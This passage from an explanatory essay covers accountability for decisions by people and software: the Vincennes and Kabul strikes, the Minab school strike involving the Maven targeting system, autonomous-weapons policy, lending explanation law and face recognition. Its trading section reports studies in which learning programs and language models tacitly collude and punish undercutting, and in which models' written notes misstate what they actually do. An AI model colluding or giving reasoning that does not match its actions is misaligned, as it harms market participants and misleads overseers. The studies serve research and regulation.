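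Fogarty's explanation is an inference, because the tapes recorded the aircraft and the operators' actions at their consoles but not their thoughts. Later writers have proposed another cause. Aegis had changed its identification number for the airliner, and the old number then went to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so someone who looked up the old number would have read out correct figures for the wrong aircraft. The display may also have contributed, since the large screens did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Nobody could rerun those seven minutes without the false F-14 report, or with a better display, to find out which explanation was right.

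The inquiry did not recommend punishing the captain, Will Rogers, because it judged his decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. The legal test therefore protected a commander whose subordinates had misled him. It would presumably also protect one who received a wrong answer from a learned model, if he had good grounds to trust the model.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Rogers had only minutes to decide, but more time does not always prevent such mistakes. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike on a car in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American analysts had spent about eight hours watching the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation.

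The analysts had intelligence that the Islamic State group would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack, and Ahmadi drove one. They saw him visit a building they connected with the group, handle a computer bag and load containers into the car. The containers apparently held water. Each action was ordinary but also fitted the attack the analysts expected. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, afterwards called the strike "righteous", and officials cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb. After journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, the military admitted its mistake on 17 September.

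Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, along with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

The team had believed that no children were present, but Said found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to miss in real time. The recording showed what was visible, but not whether anyone had noticed the child. Military documents that *The New York Times* obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2023 showed that, within minutes of the strike, analysts had reported possible civilian deaths, although early official statements said there was no sign of any.

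Said recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge the others' interpretation. This could work even if people cannot see their own biases, because the challenger has to look for evidence that the driver is innocent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the Biden administration also built up teams to prevent civilian harm after the Kabul strike. Many of those staff had gone by the time the United States attacked Iran.

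Neither disaster is a basis for estimating how often people choose the wrong target, because the military investigates ordinary strikes less thoroughly. The cases show that commanders, crews and analysts can be sincerely wrong about what they saw, and that recordings can expose these errors.

### The school in Minab

In 2026 American forces used AI for targeting on a large scale. Their main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff coordinate operations. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that they used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

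One target that day was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it described their findings anonymously to the Los Angeles Times.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility, and the label went into Maven with the other possible targets. Maven's output included the school as a recommended target for the first day.

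Staff had previously taken hours to prepare target lists and check that each target served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date information. It is unclear why they expected this. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

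Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in them, and that nothing indicated its software was to blame. According to Military Times, former military officials blamed people for supplying Maven with the outdated information. They are right that the error started with people, since the label had been wrong for years before Maven became central to American operations, and human reviewers had left it in place. But this does not answer the officials' criticism of how staff used Maven, because a tool that works as designed can still contribute to a mistake if its users think it performs a check that it does not.

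The public accounts do not establish what a learned model contributed. It may have ranked the school above other sites, or Maven may only have passed on the database's label. The accounts also conflict about the imagery. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, but images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The investigators presumably have the files that would settle this.

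In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report on the school strike in Minab, Iran, until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release, though the House version required release only to a committee. No military appears to have published an inquiry that explains what a learned model contributed to a particular strike. Secrecy alone is enough to keep the public from learning how the Minab decision was made, whether or not engineers could explain the model.

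Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission could reach its conclusion about verification without knowing how Maven worked, because the evidence that the building was a school had been visible for years.

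### The military case for these systems

Commanders have good reasons to want such software. An army that takes hours to approve a strike on a mobile missile launcher may find that the launcher has moved or fired. When missiles are approaching a ship, a person may not have time to decide at all. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, in the revised doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

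Speed could also help to protect civilians if staff used the time saved on gathering data to check targets more carefully. Staff did not use the time this way in the Iran campaign. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the demand for so large an attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

Consistency is another advantage. A model with fixed parameters and inputs can give the same score before and after a colleague's death. One of the officers who described Lavender said he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier, and that "the machine did it coldly". But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes. If it confuses police officers with militants, it will do so wherever their data look similar, whereas different analysts might disagree about some of them. Even with consistent scores, the choice of targets is inconsistent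 if commanders keep changing the threshold.

The Vincennes case supports a stronger claim, that people should sometimes trust the machine over their own impressions. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded a climbing aircraft while the crew reported a descending one. A simple alert that their reports contradicted the radar might have saved the airliner. But this is an argument for using machines to check people's claims. Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile is much harder than tracking its height, and Aegis did not identify this one as an airliner.

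Software could also recheck information that people have stopped questioning. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One anonymous source familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but the account gives no figures for false alarms or missed errors. Still, a program could compare every target's label with recent images, which no army has enough analysts to do, and someone could verify each warning by looking at the image.

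The same systems can record what information staff had and when they approved a target, which would give a court much of what the legal test requires. This helps only if the army keeps the record and lets investigators see it.

### Rules for weapons and rules for lists

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response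 to the legal and ethical concerns.

This definition excludes a program that only recommends targets for a person to approve, even if the person approves each one in 20 seconds. It would therefore exclude Lavender, as the officers described it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from data to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued for clearer definitions, because people use the term "autonomous weapon" for different kinds of systems. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

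The revised targeting doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the reporting on the doctrine, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance does not specify how much a person must examine before approving a target.

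The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, it counts a weapon as unpredictable if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. A weapon that relied on a very opaque model could therefore be unlawful under such a treaty, whatever the weapon's error rate. A simple weapon could also count as unpredictable if its user did not know who might walk past its sensors.

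Governments discussed these proposals in November 2026 at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

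Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations.

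Such an instrument would apply to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Outsiders may struggle to tell which attacks involved one, and Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people took part in a particular attack. Existing law already covers both these weapons and systems that list targets for a person to approve. A commander who approves a name from a program's list has the same duty to verify the target as one who receives the name from an analyst.

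## Trading and lending

A fund does not have to tell buyers why it is selling shares, and they rarely ask. But the law often requires a bank to tell an applicant why it refused her a loan, because she can use the reason to correct a mistake, improve her chances next time or challenge discrimination.

The reason for a trade can still matter to a regulator. American law forbids spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A trader who places the same order in good faith and then changes his mind has not spoofed. Price-fixing depends on an agreement between competitors. Legislators wrote both rules with people in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to a machine-learning model whose owner neither intended the result nor agreed to it.

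### How a trading program learns a policy

A credit model learns from past loans, where the lender knows who repaid. A trading program often cannot learn this way, because nobody knows what the best order would have been. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions, receives a reward for each, such as the profit, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The resulting rule for what to do in each situation is called its policy.

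Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, stores its results in a table. Each row is a situation the program can meet, called a state, and each column is an action. The number in each cell, Q, estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each trade the program updates one cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just made + ρ × highest Q in the next state)

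Here α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ makes later profits count for less than immediate ones. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95 in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Suppose the cell for a large order and the highest Q in the next state are both 40. A profit of 3 then raises the cell to 40.01, and a loss of 10 lowers it to 39.88.

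The program usually takes the action with the highest Q in its row. At first it also chooses many actions at random to discover better ones, but these random choices become rarer until the policy settles.

In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, each state combined the previous price (31 levels), the asset's previous value (10 levels) and its current value (10 levels). The program could choose among 15 order sizes, so its table had 3,100 rows and 46,500 cells. An engineer can look up any order and see that it had the highest number in its row. But that number is a weighted average of past results, with no record of what the other traders were doing at the time.

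### Profits above the competitive level

Dou and colleagues had two such programs trade repeatedly in the same simulated market. Both knew what the asset would be worth at the end of each period. Other participants traded at random or responded only to the price, and a market maker set the price after seeing the total of the orders. A large purchase pushed the price up, which reduced both programs' profits. Each program could gain by trading heavily, but the two would earn more if both held back.

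The researchers measured how far the programs held back by calculating

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 when traders act as a perfect cartel. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Yet their average result was well above 0 across a wide range of markets. In one market with little random trading it was about 0.75, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level.

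To find out what sustained these profits, the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for one period. It gained at the other's expense. In the next period both programs traded heavily, which reduced both their profits, and then both cut back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a large enough price movement triggers a punishment that makes cheating unattractive. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. This counterfactual test shows that the restraint depended on access to past prices.

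In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also earned more than competitive profits, but neither reacted when the other traded heavily. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning. A large order can lose a lot if random traders buy at the same time. The program then lowers its estimate for large orders and seldom tries them again, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. After a lucky profit, it repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Both programs end up avoiding large orders, and each benefits from the other's restraint. The researchers call the price-trigger result "artificial intelligence" and the result of the bias "artificial stupidity".

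In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this "collusion". He asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent. His objection is most convincing for the learning bias, since programs that ignore each other are hardly conspiring. It is weaker for the price trigger, where each program's behaviour makes it costly for the other to compete. In both cases, prices in the simulated market reflected less information, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving prices.

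Human cartels usually leave better evidence. In 2015 four large banks pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate exchange rates, after investigators obtained messages from a chat room whose members called themselves "The Cartel". Those traders had to communicate to coordinate, and their messages were good evidence of why they traded as they did.

### Telling a cartel from a habit

Profits alone do not show whether traders are punishing each other. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one participant to cheat in the copy, and comparing the other's response with what it did in the original. Most of their subjects were language models, which they also tested in a simpler market where two firms set prices.

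In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model against a scripted rival that copied the model's last price, and separately trained the same model against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In the runs they describe most fully, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have distinguished the pairs by their prices or profits. When one member of the first pair cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the other member matched the cut, and the model that had cut its price first lost money. Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, and models trained against the undercutting rival did this in only four of nine runs.

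The models also wrote notes about their plans, but the notes did not reliably predict what the models did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts. Several openly available models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses, but none of these models retaliated, so a regulator who relied on the notes would have wrongly suspected them.

Rerunning a model is harder when someone else operates it. Two copies of the same market with no forced change should produce identical answers if the random choices are fixed. Tran and Yu found that the copies agreed in 94–98% of calls to models they ran themselves, but in only 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's models through its online service. They could still compare averages, but they needed more runs to separate the effect of the forced change from chance.

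These experiments are evidence of what learning programs can do, but not much evidence of how often trading firms' programs do it. The markets were simplified, and the language models Tran and Yu trained were small. Dou and colleagues' programs took 20 million to 50 billion trading periods to settle. Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders showed the same learning bias, but in a market with little random trading their punishments were too weak to make cheating unprofitable.

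### The Flash Crash

A market can be hard to explain even when people wrote the rules its programs follow. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. The SEC investigated with the CFTC, which regulates futures, and they published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the page for the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

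The regulators concluded that a large investor's selling program had triggered the crash. The program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

That rule was easy to understand, but its effect depended on what other traders did. If they had traded 10,000 contracts in the previous minute, the program would aim to sell 900. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. If that raised the volume to 30,000, the program would aim to sell 2,700, even though no more investors wanted to buy. The report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in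 13 minutes as prices fell.

Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues first circulated their study *The Flash Crash* in 2010. In the 2014 version, they concluded from records of individual transactions that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell.

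In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen instead emphasise a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying where an asset is cheap and selling where it is expensive. When they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. The researchers told INSEAD Knowledge that prices had diverged across markets just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall.

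In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the same market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. Nearly six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* said that nobody knew exactly what had happened.

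The investigators had the selling program's rule and detailed records of the trades, but they could not rerun the afternoon without the program, or without Sarao, to see whether the market would still have crashed. A machine-learned trading program would have made their work harder, because they could not have read its rule. If its owner had saved a copy, they could have fed it the recorded prices and seen how its orders changed. But they still would not have known how other traders would have responded to those different orders.

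### What traders know about their own trades

Professional traders may be skilled at one decision and poor at a similar-looking one. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) studied managers whose portfolios averaged $573 million and compared each purchase or sale with a random alternative, such as selling a different holding from the same portfolio. The managers' purchases did better than the random alternatives, but their sales did worse.

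The researchers attribute this to attention. Managers appear to study a company carefully before buying it, but often sell to raise money for the next purchase. When selling, they tended to choose holdings whose prices had recently risen or fallen sharply, presumably because those came to mind first. Their sales were better on days when a company announced its earnings, which gave them a reason to look at it closely.

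The study provides evidence about the quality of the decisions and the pattern behind them, but it did not test whether managers could describe that pattern. A manager who says she sold a share to raise cash may be right about why she sold something that day but still not know why she picked that share from the hundred she held.

Some traders say they act on a gut feeling, and slight evidence suggests that bodily signals help them. In 2016 Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues asked 18 traders at a London hedge fund to count their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. The traders were more accurate than a comparison group, and the most accurate among them tended to have made more money and lasted longer in the job. If bodily signals influence trades, a trader may have no reason to give beyond the feeling itself. But the sample was small, and critics of the test point out that people can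 score well by guessing from a typical heart rate. The correlation with profit also cannot show that a bodily signal caused any particular trade.

Choice blindness, which psychologists first demonstrated with photographs of faces, also affects financial choices. In a 2013 study, Owen McLaughlin and Jason Somerville asked 100 people to choose between pensions and then secretly switched some of the choices. Participants detected at most 37% of the switches. When they explained a pension they had not chosen, most gave reasons that fitted their original preference, but about a fifth gave reasons that implied a different preference. The participants were members of the public, so professional investors might do better.

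### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The lender must either state them or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score.

The regulation's official commentary requires lenders to give their actual reasons, even when an applicant would not see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the parts of the file he actually reviewed. The law therefore requires faithful reasons whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, but the reasons for an officer's decision are harder to check. If the baker's loan officer cites her short trading history, which he did read, his letter looks correct even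 if he refused her because of her district.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, stated in 2022 guidance that the law makes no exception for complex models. Under that guidance, a lender cannot use such a model for these decisions if it cannot identify accurate reasons for them. The bureau also warned that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to check them. In 2023 it added that lenders could not pick the nearest reason on the sample form if the real one was not listed. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew both documents.

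### One refusal, two main reasons

Even when a lender can read its model, it may not be obvious which reason to give. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and credit history, each on a scale from 0 to 1, using the formula

score = 3 × income + 2 × history

and approves anyone who scores at least 2.5. An applicant with 0.5 for income and 0.3 for history scores 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, and the lender refuses her. To find the main reason, it compares her with somebody else and sees which input cost her more points.

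| Compared with | Points lost on income | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (0.6, 0.3) | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | Income |
| The average approved applicant (0.6, 0.8) | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | History |

Both rows are calculated correctly. Her income is lower than most applicants' and her credit history is typical, but her history is much worse than that of people who get loans. The reason therefore depends on whom the lender compares her with. Shapley values have the same problem, because for a weighted sum like this one they are exactly the differences in the table.

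The lender could instead tell her what would have changed the result. She needed another 0.4 points, which she could have gained by raising her income score from 0.5 to about 0.63 or her history score from 0.3 to 0.5. The income change is smaller on these scales, but she may find it easier to repair her credit history than to get a better-paid job.

This is a practical problem because the commentary on Regulation B leaves lenders free to choose a method. For example, they may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, much as in the table. A lender could therefore follow the rules and still choose the comparison that gives the less embarrassing reason. A regulator could prevent this by requiring lenders to choose one comparison in advance and tell applicants what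 it is.

A loan officer's explanation has the same ambiguity. If he tells an applicant that her income was too low, he may be comparing her with the last few people he saw, the bank's typical customer or some ideal borrower. He has probably never had to decide which, and he will not specify it in his letter. With the model, the lender can at least calculate the result of every comparison.

### European duties

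The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk.

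The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and shares its weakness that a company can choose which true counterfactual to mention.

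The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A 2023 ruling had already extended the rules on automated decisions to companies that only calculate a score, if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to build in record-keeping and human oversight, and make the output clear enough for a lender to interpret and use properly. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, but the data protection rules that the court interpreted already apply.

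The American rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. The European right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to automated ones. If the baker's bank were in the EU, she would have a stronger claim to an explanation of a refusal by a model than of one by her loan officer.

### What influences loan officers

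Lenders' records show that facts no loan officer would mention in a letter can affect approvals. Kristle Cortés, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura reported in 2016 that American lenders approved more mortgage applications on sunny days and fewer on overcast ones. The effect was stronger where officers had more discretion and weaker where the review was more automated. Since the day's weather doesn't affect whether an applicant will repay, this is fairly good evidence that officers' moods affected their decisions.

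The time of day may also matter. Tobias Baer and Simone Schnall (2021) studied how 30 credit officers at a large bank decided whether to let struggling borrowers change their repayment terms. Officers approved fewer requests as midday approached and more again after lunch. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, although it could also arise if officers tended to leave difficult cases until late morning.

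An unstated influence can also carry useful information. In a 2017 study of an Indian bank, Raymond Fisman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikrant Vig found that officers lent more to borrowers who shared their religion or caste, and that these borrowers were also more likely to repay. If officers had simply been favouring their own group, those loans would probably have turned out worse. The officers may have been better at judging people whose background they knew. A borrower from another group would still have been less likely to get a loan, without being told why.

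These studies measure influences across many decisions, so they cannot show that the weather or an officer's religion decided a particular case. Officers were also not asked for their reasons. Some may have known they were harsher when tired, though they probably would not have written this to an applicant.

Automating a lending decision removes the effects of mood and fatigue, but not necessarily unequal treatment. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. At lenders that took applications mainly online, the gap was about as wide as at other lenders for one large class of mortgages, but narrower for mortgages insured by the federal government. A regulator can test a model for such gaps before anyone uses it, but can usually find them in loan officers'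 decisions only after those decisions are made.

### What financial supervisors want explained

Supervisors also need explanations, to check that a bank understands its own risks. A September 2025 paper published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, points out that existing rules on banks' models seldom mention explainability but effectively require it, because banks must document, test and justify those models. The paper also warns that post hoc explanations can be inaccurate or unstable.

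The institute suggested that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performed better and the bank added safeguards. One safeguard would limit how much such a model could reduce the capital a bank must hold against losses. Since a readable model of loan applicants is often nearly as accurate as an opaque one, a bank would have to show how much better its opaque credit model performed.

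The Bank of England has been more concerned with how models interact. Its Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act in ways that made it more likely, or might collude without their managers intending or knowing it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that programs trained on similar data, or built on the same underlying model, may all make the same mistakes. Markets can work well despite individual traders' mistakes only if those mistakes are independent.

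A firm could explain each of its program's trades perfectly without ruling out any of these problems. To look for them, a supervisor would have to run several firms' programs together in a simulated market and force one to change its behaviour, as Dou and colleagues did. This would require firms to hand over working copies of programs they normally keep secret from competitors.

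## Identifying people

The man in a shop's security footage either is or is not the man in a police photograph, whereas lenders can disagree about whether an applicant deserves a loan. Researchers can therefore measure the accuracy of identifications by giving people and software the same pairs of faces or fingerprints and counting the mistakes. If a method is accurate enough, a court may not need to know how it works, but it does need to know how accurate the method is on evidence as poor as that in the case.

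### From a photograph to a match

A face-recognition program first finds the face in an image, then rotates and crops it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A deep network converts the result into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called an embedding. The program compares two photographs by computing a score for how similar their embeddings are.

In 2015, Google researchers published FaceNet, a design for a network that learns to recognize faces. The training program takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It checks whether the embeddings of the two matching photographs are closer to each other than to the stranger's by a set margin. If they are not, it adjusts the network's parameters to bring the matching embeddings closer together and push the stranger's away. After enough adjustments, the network also works on people who were not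 in the training photographs.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. The camera frame is (0.6, 0.8, 0), photograph A is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and photograph B is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results:

frame and A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

frame and B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

With a threshold of 0.9, the program reports A as a match and not B.

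A defendant who asks which of the numbers means "same nose" will probably find that none does, because training depends only on how close the lists are to each other. Replacing the first two numbers in every list, x and y, with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 changes the frame to roughly (0.99, −0.14, 0) and photograph A to (0.99, 0.14, 0). Their similarity is still 0.96, and all other similarities also stay the same. The two versions of the network would make identical matches, so training does not favour either. Even if the first number measured the nose in one version, in the other it would combine that measurement with the second number.

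Embeddings still contain information that people can recognise. Connor Parde and colleagues showed in 2017 that they could work out the angle of a person's head from the embeddings of a network trained only to identify people. Two photographs may therefore score as similar partly because of how they were taken.

Some researchers explain matches with saliency maps, which show which parts of two photographs made them similar. A typical method covers small patches of one photograph and colours those that change the similarity score most. In 2020, Jonathan Williford and colleagues devised a test of whether such maps are faithful. They replaced one region of a face, such as the nose, with an artificial one, so they knew where the two versions differed and could check whether the map highlighted that region as the difference.

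Even a faithful map shows only where the software found a similarity. If it highlights the nose, the cause could be the nose's shape, a shadow beside it or the angle of the head. An engineer could investigate by changing the lighting in the image and rerunning the comparison.

### Searching a million faces

Searching a database is riskier than comparing two photographs, because every extra face is another chance of a false match. Suppose police search one million faces with software that wrongly matches different people once in a million comparisons. Each search will return one wrong candidate on average. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the man they want is in the database, and a 95% chance that the software finds him if he is. Each search will return 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right candidates on average, so the share of candidates who are right is

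0.475 / (0.475 + 1) ≈ 0.32

About two in three candidates are innocent, even though the software makes only one false match per million comparisons. The size of the database makes a large difference:

| Faces searched | Wrong candidates per search | Right candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.475 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.475 | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.475 | 5% |

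The table assumes the man is equally likely to be in each database, although in practice he is less likely to be in a small one. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, advertises a database of more than 50 billion images. At one false match per million comparisons, searching 50 billion images would return 50,000 wrong candidates, so a company with a database that large has to use a much stricter threshold or show only the best few results.

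Many police face searches set no minimum similarity score. NIST, the American standards institute that tests face recognition programs, distinguishes "identification", where the software returns only candidates who score above a threshold, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero (NIST, 2019). In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces in the database, however low their scores. It therefore returns a ranked list of wrong candidates when the culprit is not in the database.

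In a separate 2019 study, NIST found that many programs falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A tenfold increase in false matches would have the same effect as searching ten million faces instead of one million, reducing the share of correct candidates from 32% to 5%.

Other evidence can make up for this. Suppose the culprit's phone was near the shop at the time, which is true of only one innocent person in a thousand. If police keep only the candidates whose phones were there, each search still leaves an average of 0.475 right candidates but only 0.001 wrong ones, so any remaining candidate is almost certainly the culprit. Looking at the photographs again helps much less. The software selected the wrong candidates because they look like the culprit, so many of them will also look right to a detective.

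### Accuracy with faces

In a 2018 paper, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues compared how well people and software judged 20 difficult pairs of face photographs. Each person rated how sure they were that the two photographs in a pair showed the same person. The researchers then calculated how often a pair showing the same person would get a higher rating than a pair showing different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

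| Who compared the faces | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers (people with a natural gift for faces) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Program from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best program from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, software improved from the students' level to that of the best professionals. The students were at a disadvantage because they saw each pair for 30 seconds, while the professionals had up to three months and could use their usual tools. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best program's scores gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings, presumably because people and software made different mistakes.

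Software has improved since. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a program from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people who were in the database, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in it returned a false match. If police ran 1,000 such searches and half the people were in the database, they would get about 499 correct matches and, on average, 0.5 false ones. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another developer, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since 2025. The announcement does not include the error rates.

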